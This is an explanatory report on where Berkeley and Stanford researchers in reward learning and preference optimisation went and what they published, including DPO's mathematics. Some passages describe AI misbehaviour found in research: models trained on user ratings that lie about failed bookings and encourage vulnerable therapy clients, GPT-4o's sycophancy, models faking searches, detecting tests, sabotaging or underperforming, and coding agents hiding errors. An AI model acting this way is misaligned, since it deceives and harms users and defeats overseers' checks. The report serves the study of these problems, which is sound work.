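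Sharing students with other professors made it easier for Dragan to leave. She and Russell both advised Carroll and Chan, and a student with a second adviser loses less when the first takes a company job. But the second adviser may know a different subject. Klein can guide work on language agents as well as anyone, but Dragan was the person at Berkeley whose main interest was modelling how people depart from rational choice.

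Laidlaw's papers show that she remained an active collaborator. ML Anthology lists three projects from 2024 and 2025 that they published together and that were not already in print when she left:

- AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant that infers what a person is building.
- A new definition of reward hacking. This work began with a 2023 workshop paper by the same three people, before her leave.
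- A 2024 workshop paper on supervising AI when human feedback is unreliable.

All three papers fit her earlier research agenda. The one on unreliable feedback is closest to the question she had worked on at Berkeley, partly with Laidlaw. In 2022 the two published a model of human behavior designed to allow for systematic mistakes as well as random ones.

The lab had begun to change subject before Dragan left, and the theses reflect this. Bobu studied robots whose reward functions leave out something that matters to the person. Suppose a robot arm's reward can depend only on speed and on distance from the table, and a person pushes the arm away from a laptop. No weighting of speed and distance explains the push well, but a robot that assumes its list of features is complete will still adjust one of the weights and learn the wrong lesson. Bobu and Dragan worked on how a robot can detect this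 problem and then learn the missing feature from the person. Lin worked instead on agents that communicate in language, and Carroll on AI systems that change what their users want.

It is unclear whether Dragan has admitted any students since 2024. CHAI's page lists four doctoral students who started in 2024 or 2025. Russell advises two of them, one jointly with Nika Haghtalab, and the page names no adviser for the other two. It covers only people connected with the centre, so Dragan could have taken on students it does not list.

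Newcomers are still joining the field. Karim Abdel Sadek is working on better ways to learn human preferences. Mark Bedaywi lists inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games among his interests. Michelle Li came to study human-AI assistance after two years at Waymo, where she worked partly on reward learning. Julian Yocum studied under Hadfield-Menell at MIT before coming to Berkeley.

However, CHAI's intake seems to have shrunk. Of the doctoral students it lists as current, 12 started between 2020 and 2022 and only six between 2023 and 2025. The decline began with the 2023 entrants, whom Berkeley admitted before Dragan announced her leave, so her move did not start it. CHAI's page may also be out of date and omit recent arrivals. If the decline is real, it makes the centre more dependent on Russell, who finished his doctorate in 1986.

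Other Berkeley professors now supervise work on related problems, usually with language models instead of robots. Jacob Steinhardt chaired the committee for Pan's *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026). Eve Fleisig, one of Klein's students, used disagreement among people's preferences to train and test models for whole populations of users, then took a postdoctoral post at Princeton. Josh Kang wrote a thesis on using language models to simulate users, a new way to model humans, and went to the French AI company Mistral. Berkeley students can still study what people want from AI, but they are less likely to start from the mathematics of human choice.

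### The groups that former students run

When CHAI announced the jobs of three graduating students in 2020, Fisac and Hadfield-Menell were going to universities and the third to DeepMind. With Bajcsy and Bobu, at least four of Dragan's former students now lead university groups, although other professors helped advise some of them. Dragan had worked at Berkeley for about eight years before her leave, so the field gained roughly one new group leader every two years. Few professors train their successors at that rate, and a long absence from Berkeley could leave the field with several fewer future professors.

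Of the four groups, Bajcsy's has the clearest public record of where students go. The CMU Intent Lab lists four current doctoral students and two who left in 2025. Ravi Pandya went to Nuro, a self-driving company, and Ran Tian went to NVIDIA's autonomous-driving research group. Masayoshi Tomizuka of Berkeley co-advised Tian's thesis, which was on safe and aligned robots built on large pretrained models. Of five master's students, undergraduates and interns who have left, two started doctorates, one started a research master's degree and two joined self-driving companies.

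None of these seven people went to a frontier developer, but both doctoral students left university research. For the next generation of professors, that matters more than which company they chose. Two people are too few to establish a trend, and roboticists were taking self-driving jobs long before ChatGPT.

Bajcsy's group has kept working on reward learning. In 2024 it published a method for teaching rewards to camera-guided robots with as little human feedback as possible. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, a 2026 paper that the CMU Intent Lab lists as under review, argues that a robot's reward model has to learn from bad behaviour as well as good. A model trained only on examples of a robot putting a cup down gently has little basis for giving a low score to a robot that drops one.

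Bobu's first doctoral students at MIT could have started no earlier than autumn 2024, so they will finish around 2030 if they take as long as CHAI's alumni did. Doctoral students also do a lot of teaching, so a lab with fewer of them has fewer people to introduce undergraduates to the subject. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bobu mentored six younger students on reward learning and related problems. By the time of her CV, two had started doctorates, two were on master's courses, one was still an undergraduate and one worked at Tesla. One of the two doctoral students, Sampada Deglurkar, worked on safety guarantees for robots and vehicles and was looking for a research job as part of BAIR's class of 2026.

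Hadfield-Menell's students have moved into work quite different from inferring rewards. In April 2025 Stephen Casper, who works on AI governance, was also a research resident at the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, according to SCAI.

Hadfield-Menell has nonetheless continued some of the older work. His Algorithmic Alignment Group lists a 2025 paper with Bobu, *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, about assistants that cannot start with a complete list of the goals a person might have. The method that Fisac's group proposed in 2026 needs such a list, which is its main limitation.

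He has also worked with students who stayed at Berkeley. In 2024 he published a paper with Laidlaw and Anand Siththaranjan about raters who differ in ways that a reward model's data doesn't capture. An ordinary reward model combines their preferences into one score per answer. The paper's method estimates a range of scores, so a developer can tell an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half dislike. Through collaborations like this, former students can provide some of the guidance that Berkeley's students might otherwise have had from Dragan.

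### Safety nonprofits as a training ground

CHAI's alumni list has as many people at safety nonprofits as at the three big developers. Some helped found the organisations they work for. Gleave is chief executive of FAR AI, which he co-founded to start and speed up new lines of alignment research, according to his Foresight Institute biography. Emmons also co-founded FAR AI, and Gates leads its work with the research community. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.

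These organisations offer some of what a university lab does, including the freedom to publish criticism of AI companies. They also train people. MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, and Filan works there as a research manager. Emmons and Casper each lead a "stream", a group of trainees working on related topics. A newcomer can learn from several people trained at Berkeley or by its graduates without enrolling in a doctorate.

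But they mostly teach something different. In April 2026, MATS described Emmons's stream as developing tests that outsiders can use to check AI systems for safety. Possible topics included whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, whether a model might have secret loyalties, and how to automate audits. Chan has also changed subject. At Berkeley, he and Dragan studied how human irrationality affects reward inference. He now tests language models at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. Gleave's doctoral work included a way to measure how much two reward functions differ, but FAR AI was set up to support many kinds of alignment research.

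They have good reasons for the change. Developers are already releasing models that may be dangerous, and outside testers can find problems that a better theory of human choice would not reveal. A short mentoring programme also suits questions that a trainee can answer in months, but it is a poor substitute for a doctorate when the problem, like reward inference, needs years of mathematics and experiments with people. A nonprofit also cannot award the doctorate that universities normally require of new professors.

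### A broken pipeline or a relocated one

Berkeley kept producing professors after 2020, as Bobu's appointment shows, although CHAI's own list suggests that it stopped then. Counting Bıyık and the former postdoc at Utah, at least seven people who trained in reward learning at Berkeley now lead university groups, and at least two of them took up their posts after ChatGPT's release. A student who wanted to learn the subject in 2022 had strong reasons to go to Berkeley or Stanford, but one applying today could also consider Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Southern California, Utah or either of the two groups at MIT. With the field spread out like this, one professor's move to a company can no longer remove so much of it at once.

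Even so, a smaller share of graduates now become professors. In the enlarged group, four of the ten who left by 2022 became professors, but only one of the ten who left later did. At the later rate, a professor would have to graduate ten doctoral students to produce one group leader, which could take a small lab a decade or more. Some of the recent graduates may still return to universities, which would raise the later rate, but it would have to rise a good deal for the newer groups to produce new group leaders as quickly as Dragan's lab did.

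Berkeley has probably lost the most. Dragan's former students have taken much of her research to other universities, and much of what remains of CHAI's doctoral training depends on Russell. The field as a whole can still train students. Whether it keeps producing professors depends largely on the students who graduate from the newer groups around 2030. Companies may offer them even more than they offered the class of 2026.

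## Berkeley graduates in OpenAI's safety research

At Berkeley, Micah Carroll, Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins studied how machines can learn from people. All three now work at OpenAI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI lists Toyer on the company's model safety team and Watkins as a member of its technical staff. Carroll had joined OpenAI's safety team by December 2025, while on leave from his doctorate, according to the MATS page *Micah Carroll*. He had published a warning about a training practice before it caused problems for OpenAI.

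### Preferences that the system can change

An assistance game treats what a person wants as hidden from the machine but fixed. As a doctoral student, Carroll studied what happens when the machine can change what the person wants. A system rewarded for satisfying people later on can gain by making them easier to satisfy. Carroll lists a 2022 paper with Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan on how to estimate and penalise the shifts in taste that recommender systems cause.

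Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematics by letting each action, a, change the person's reward setting, θ, as well as the state of the world, s:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here θ covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and moods. The designer now has to decide which θ to use when scoring each step. Two obvious choices are:

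- current preferences: R(step 1; θ₁) + R(step 2; θ₂) + R(step 3; θ₃) + …
- initial preferences: R(step 1; θ₁) + R(step 2; θ₁) + R(step 3; θ₁) + …

In one of their examples, a recommender system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates conspiracy theories at first, so being shown one is worth −100 to him. After that he likes them, and each one is worth +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the system scores each recommendation by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him ten conspiracy theories scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so its best strategy is to convert him. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

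Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences would protect him only if the developer recorded them before he changed. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded them, the system would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and argue that the usual practice of learning a reward model and then optimising it can have the same effect. A therapy chatbot that had learned a client's initial views might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have questioned.

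A system that plans only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, since the rewards over two steps add up to zero. But a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously good. Each objective either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations.

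The examples depend on numbers that the researchers chose, and they don't prove that every objective must fail. More troublingly, the researchers point out that one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether influence is bad. Bob's figures would fit a reluctant piano pupil who came to love practising just as well. Carroll and colleagues were still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whether a friend's present or future preferences count.

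### Training a model on its users' ratings

Users' ratings are an appealing source of reward for a chatbot because they are free to the developer and show what customers like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model would learn from them. Marcus Williams, then at MATS, shared first authorship with Carroll, and Dragan was a co-author.

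They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated Llama's replies. After each round, the team trained Llama to produce more replies like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated. Then they collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had gone through. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also agreed with political views, however extreme, and encouraged therapy clients to act on destructive wishes.

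Most real therapy clients probably wouldn't reward that last behaviour, so the team made only some of the simulated clients vulnerable to it. Suppose 98 of 100 clients approve only of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement. An assistant gets 98 good ratings if it gives everyone honest advice, two if it encourages everyone, and 100 if it can tell the clients apart and gives each what they approve of.

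The trained model learned to tell vulnerable clients from the rest. Even when only 2% of clients were vulnerable, it encouraged harmful behaviour in them and treated the others properly. It identified them from their background descriptions, which implied, for instance, that someone was gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not say that vulnerable clients were gullible.

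The team's remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training material. The team also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected nothing wrong with the manipulative models. When only 2% of clients were vulnerable, the models' scores were the same as before training.

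The team also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the client. Williams and colleagues called this "motivated reasoning", though they cautioned that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The experiment's main weakness is that it involved no real users. The researchers designed simulated users who would reward bad behaviour, so the results show how training with such users affects a model, not how common they are. Williams and colleagues argued that the 2% result makes this matter less, because a few such users are enough to produce the behaviour. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. But conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the models mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had, and the experiment did not test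 the slow change in preferences that Carroll's theory describes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April, five months after the study came out, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Monday, the company was restoring the previous version.

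The GPT-4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, in which it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

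OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the mistake. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but a small group of users in a trial seemed to like it, and the company gave more weight to the users' reaction. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings OpenAI had used in training, so it was unlikely to show that those ratings were misleading.

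The episode supports the general warning in the 2024 study, but not its most alarming finding. There is no evidence that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people, and the ratings were only one of several changes in the update. The model was also sycophantic with so many users that the company noticed the problem within two days. A model that misbehaved with only 2% of users could have gone undetected for much longer.

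OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before releases, and that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if users seemed happy. It did not mention the Berkeley study in its account, so there is no evidence that the company had taken notice of the research before it hired two of its authors.

### What Carroll has published at OpenAI

Carroll and Williams now work together at OpenAI, mostly on predicting how a new model will behave before the public gets it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described their method in June 2026, with Carroll as the corresponding author. It works as follows:

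1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
4. Use those counts to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then check the forecast against real conversations after release.

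The team applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations with models in the GPT-5 series. They focused on cases where the rate of some misbehaviour had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. For banned content, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with seven using OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the company had already used the method to inform release decisions.

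Some forecasts were much worse. The team predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the true figure was 35.2. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

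Its other advantage is that models rarely recognise it as a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or tests, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with the public.

This work addresses a problem that Carroll and Williams found in 2024, when standard tests failed to detect their manipulative models. A sample of real conversations is more likely than those tests to include the users with whom a model misbehaves. At OpenAI they also co-wrote a December 2025 paper on monitorability, which is how well an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. The paper continues their interest in how training distorts that reasoning.

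The deployment work is much less informative about changing preferences. One of the 20 categories, emotional reliance on the chatbot, is close to Carroll's old subject, but the method forecast only 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, about a third of the true figure of 32.1. The simulation also replaces only one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues reported that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments, but even several turns would not show how a chatbot changes what someone wants over months.

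Carroll has also tried to make the method useful outside the company. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. For recent models, the forecasts based on WildChat were on average within about a factor of three of the true rates of misbehaviour. They were far less accurate for misbehaviour that involves tools and long tasks, which the older conversations rarely contain. University researchers can therefore use the method to study ordinary chat, but they still need data that only companies hold to study AI agents.

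### Toyer and deliberative alignment

Sam Toyer did his doctorate under Stuart Russell. According to his CHAI profile, he is interested in making agents that can "infer and act in accordance with the preferences of their owners". He also worked on imitation learning, in which a system copies a person's demonstrations. Both require a machine to work out what someone wants from examples.

At OpenAI, Toyer was one of 15 authors of a method that starts from written rules instead. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argued that earlier safety training failed partly because models had to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples". In RLHF, a company may write detailed rules for the people who rate answers, but the model sees only the results of their ratings. In deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the rules and reasons about them before it answers. OpenAI trained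 its o-series of reasoning models this way:

1. The team trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They gave this model a large number of prompts that raised safety questions, each with the relevant rules attached. The model wrote out its reasoning, referring to the rules, and then an answer.
3. A separate reward model, which could also see the rules, scored the results, and the team kept the good ones.
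4. They removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers anyway. To do this, it had to learn what the rules said and when they applied.
5. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which the same reward model scored its answers against the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a request for help hiding from the police. The model decodes the message, detects the attempt to trick it, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

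OpenAI compared o1, the first model in the series, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models in 2024. o1 was better at refusing disguised harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. Earlier safety training had often improved one of these at the expense of the other. The method's safety training needed no answers or ratings from people, which made it much cheaper to extend to new rules.

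Step 4 is a form of imitation learning, but the demonstrations come from a model instead of a person. OpenAI decides in advance what people want and writes it down, instead of using a method that infers it. Whoever writes such rules will leave something out, a problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied in *Inverse Reward Design*. A model that can reason may be better than a simple robot at identifying a rule's purpose, but the training rewards it for following the rules as the reward model interprets them, not for evaluating whether the rules are right.

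In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research used the method to train models not to lie, sabotage work or deliberately underperform. Across 26 tests, the rate of such covert behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. Part of that fall could be due to models detecting that they were being tested. When Carroll's team later ran the newer GPT-5.2 on tests from the same project, the model wrote in about 27% of cases that it was being evaluated.

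Other researchers have looked for what the written rules miss. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) adds worked cases to the rules, much as a court uses earlier judgments alongside the law. This brings back examples as a way to explain what a rule means. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour that remains after the training to the base model, and tries to reduce it while the model is answering.

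Toyer did bring one line of his Berkeley research to OpenAI, but it was about security. In his last years at Berkeley, he and Watkins studied how users get language models to ignore their instructions or safety training, according to the dblp publication list *Olivia Watkins*. They helped create StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how well a model resists such attempts. OpenAI used it for the main safety comparison in its announcement of deliberative alignment.

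Watkins's advisers at Berkeley were Pieter Abbeel and Trevor Darrell, and she was interested in better ways for people to supervise AI agents as they learn. At OpenAI she appears to have moved to measuring what models can do. Summify's *Olivia Watkins*, a machine-written summary of a video and so a weak source, places her on the team that evaluates the company's most advanced models and credits her with work on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software problems.

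### What OpenAI gained from Berkeley

OpenAI mainly hired able researchers to work on problems other than reward learning. None of the work described here infers a reward function from human behaviour, models how people depart from rational choice, or trains a system to allow for changing preferences. Toyer and Watkins had already moved toward testing language models before they left Berkeley, so OpenAI did not pull them away from reward learning, but it did give them larger models to work on.

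Carroll's worry that people's reactions can mislead a developer still shapes his research, but he now measures the damage instead of designing an objective that would avoid it. The work of his colleague Hannah Sheahan comes closest to changing how OpenAI treats user feedback. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Sheahan used models to find conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. She stressed that mood was a clue to where something had gone wrong, not a target for training.

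The 2024 study's findings support using feedback this way, since a model cannot learn to game a signal that is never used to reward it. But Sheahan does not cite the study, and OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful after April 2025.

The move has clearly helped Carroll's research. In 2024 he and Williams had to simulate their users, but two years later they could study more than a million real conversations, which a university could not have given them. When Carroll left, before finishing his doctorate, Berkeley lost the student who led its work on changing preferences. OpenAI is well placed to take up that work because it can see how the same people talk to a chatbot over months or years, but it has not yet published a way to train a model that takes changing preferences into account.

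## The Stanford authors of direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a way to train a language model on comparisons between answers without first building a reward model. Six Stanford researchers published it in May 2023: the doctoral students Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell, and the professors Stefano Ermon, Christopher Manning and Chelsea Finn. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, adopted it within months. All three students later went to AI companies, though the evidence for Sharma's move is thin.

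### What DPO removed from RLHF

The reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, because the language model has to keep generating new answers for the reward model to score. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way to pursue the same goal using only the recorded comparisons.

The goal of RLHF is to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

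The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The penalty keeps the trained model close to this copy, partly because the reward model is accurate only for the kinds of answers that people rated. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has a known solution. The best possible model starts from the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

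π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward, and π\* and π_ref are the probabilities that the best model and the reference model give to that answer. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows why this is the best model. Apart from a constant, the goal amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the trained model and the right-hand side, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical.

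Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward of the first is 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, the best model is exp(1), or about 2.72, times as likely to give the first answer as the second, so it gives the first 73% of the time. With β at 1, it does so only 52.5% of the time.

A developer can't use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved it for the reward:

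r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

They then put this reward into the noisily rational formula for comparisons, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out. That leaves

P(preferred answer beats the other) = σ(β × (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the other))

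An answer's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss, which training is designed to reduce, is minus the logarithm of P, averaged over the comparisons. The loss contains no separate reward model.

If β = 0.1 and the log-ratios are +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other, the margin is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The predicted preference is then σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55, and the loss is −log(0.55) ≈ 0.60. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the predicted preference was 0.5 and the loss was about 0.69.

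Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly and tiny when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could break down without this weighting.

Skipping the reward model does not limit what DPO can learn. Reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent one reward function from every group of these equivalent functions.

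DPO still depends on a human model. Its loss assumes that raters choose in the noisily rational way, so if they systematically favour longer answers, the language model can learn to produce them. Dragan's concern about wrong human models therefore applies to DPO as much as to RLHF.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. In the first test, a version of GPT-2 continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the team knew the true reward and could compare how much each method achieved for a given amount of drift from the starting model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of drift, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the true reward. This suggests that PPO's problem here was the optimisation, not an inaccurate reward model.

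In the second test, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57% at its best setting. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The team then gave both models news articles, which this training had not included. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

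The third test used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the ones people had preferred in the data. It did about as well as a method that uses much more computation, in which the model writes 128 answers and a reward model picks the best.

That comparison was a substitute for one with PPO. The team had tried a public model trained with PPO on the same conversations, but could not get it to outperform Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no preference training. The dialogue result is therefore weak evidence of how DPO would compare with a company's well-tuned RLHF. Using GPT-4 as the judge was a smaller problem, because it agreed with people on DPO's summaries 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

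### From open models to company products

Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF when the paper came out, and that most open assistants had only learned to imitate good answers. The core of DPO takes a few lines of code, but developers didn't find data and settings that worked until about autumn 2023. The open chat models Zephyr, from the company Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), then made the method popular. *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, praised the Stanford group for apparently replacing a key part of the most advanced models with something simpler.

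DPO is still common in open models. Lambert lists examples that NVIDIA, Hugging Face and Liquid AI released in the second half of 2025. *WildTrace* (October 2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, treats DPO as one of three main ways to train a model after its initial training on text, alongside imitation and reinforcement learning. Safety researchers also use it as a routine step. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training data affects a model's alignment, they trained models to imitate 2.1 million examples and then used DPO on 150,000 pairs.

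Most of the preferences in this kind of training now come from AI models instead of people. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its open model family, describes an extreme case. The team found that training its reasoning model to imitate more answers from Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, made the reasoning model worse. They improved it with the same answers by pairing each with a poorer one and applying DPO.

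Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, give the results of an earlier experiment with this approach. They started with a model that scored 76.0% on a school mathematics test and trained it on answers from two weaker models:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| Imitating a model that scored 75.7% | 70.3% |
| Imitating a model that scored 44.4% | 46.4% |
| DPO, with the first model's answers preferred to the second's | 81.5% |

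The model learned something from the contrast between the answers that it could not have learned from either set alone. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so no person judged these pairs. DPO came out of reward learning, but developers who use it this way are no longer trying to learn what people want.

DPO seems to be less important for the most advanced models, though their developers disclose little. Lambert thinks it produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most large labs have enough engineers to run methods that can do better. Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, a late-2025 interview with the OpenAI researcher Josh McGrath, describes how the field moved on from the 2023 arguments over PPO and DPO. Attention shifted to reinforcement learning on tasks with answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.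 That shift reduced the role of learned preferences in general, not only of DPO.

Companies have also sold DPO as a service. OpenAI's customer guide, *Direct preference optimization*, explains how to upload prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. It recommends the method for tasks such as summarizing text and adjusting the tone of chat messages. Customers can set β from 0 to 2. Microsoft (2026) published its own guide in February.

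OpenAI is closing the service. It told developers that in May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and that existing customers can start new training only until 6 January 2027. The closure covers the whole fine-tuning platform, so it does not reflect on DPO in particular. The service's existence does not show that OpenAI used DPO to train its own main models.

### Known weaknesses and attempted repairs

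*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers the many studies that followed DPO. One problem is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the log-ratios in the worked example were −1 and −3 instead of +1 and −1, the loss would still be about 0.60, but the model would be only 37% as likely as the reference model to give the preferred answer. The lost probability has to go to other answers, including ones nobody has compared. A variant called ORPO counters this by adding a direct incentive to produce the preferred answer.

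The loss also keeps falling as the gap widens, so DPO can overfit by continuing to widen the gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Another variant, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets a target of 1/(2β) for the gap and penalises the model for going above or below it. When β is 0.1, the target is 5.

A third weakness is a bias toward long answers. Ermon, Finn and Rafailov worked on this with Ryan Park in a 2024 paper on separating length from quality (dblp, *Rafael Rafailov*). SimPO, a later variant, divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

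Length still caused problems during work on Olmo 3. Geng and Lambert recall models that did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which they traced to length bias in the data. Some models also introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, which is probably the limitation that matters most to large companies. PPO scores new answers that the model generates during training, whereas DPO gives the model no feedback on anything outside the data. Lambert thinks this makes DPO's best possible performance slightly lower. Adding comparisons of the model's own recent answers helps, but generating and judging those answers brings back some of the work that DPO was meant to save.

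Lambert argues that the choice of variant matters far less than the starting model and the data. If he is right, much of the academic effort after 2023 went into the less important part of the problem, although a university group can more easily change a loss function than train a better starting model.

### Where the students went

None of the three students is known to have joined a safety team.

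Eric Mitchell went to OpenAI. Before his doctorate he worked at Samsung on controlling household robots safely, according to Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Eric Mitchell*. As a final-year student of Finn and Manning, he gave a talk at MIT, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which he credited DPO with helping to start Zephyr and Tülu. By December 2024 he was one of many people credited on the safety report for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, according to dblp. No Priors' *O3 and the Next Leap in Reasoning* (2025), a podcast episode from that May, introduced him as one of the people behind o3, its successor. This suggests that he works on making models more capable, since a credit on a safety report with so many contributors is weak evidence of what he does.

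Rafael Rafailov was a reinforcement-learning researcher at Thinking Machines Lab by October 2025. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had co-founded the start-up that February. VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines challenges OpenAI's AI scaling strategy* reported on a talk in which he argued that developers should reward models for learning and improving, not only for solving the task in front of them. One of his examples was that coding agents often wrap doubtful code in a command that hides errors, because their training rewards them only for finishing the task.

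Archit Sharma probably went to Google DeepMind. The main evidence is Stackforce's *Archit S*, a third-party recruitment profile that lists him as a research scientist there from September 2024 and doesn't name a team. In 2025 he gave a guest lecture on preference optimisation in Stanford's CS224R course, which *RL for LLMs* (2026) summarises.

### What the professors' groups did next

Two of the three professors kept publishing on preferences. Finn, Ermon and their Stanford colleague Tatsunori Hashimoto published a paper at a major conference in 2026 on adapting a model to individual users from a few examples of each user's preferences. ML Anthology's *Mitchell, Eric* lists Mitchell and Sharma as co-authors. The paper addresses a question left open by ordinary DPO, which fits one model to everyone's comparisons. Finn also published a 2026 journal paper with both former students on adjusting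 a model's alignment while it is in use, according to dblp's *Archit Sharma*. Some of this research may date from before the students left.

Manning is not an author of either paper. He had worked with Finn and all three students on a 2024 paper about using small models to imitate the effects of fine-tuning large ones.

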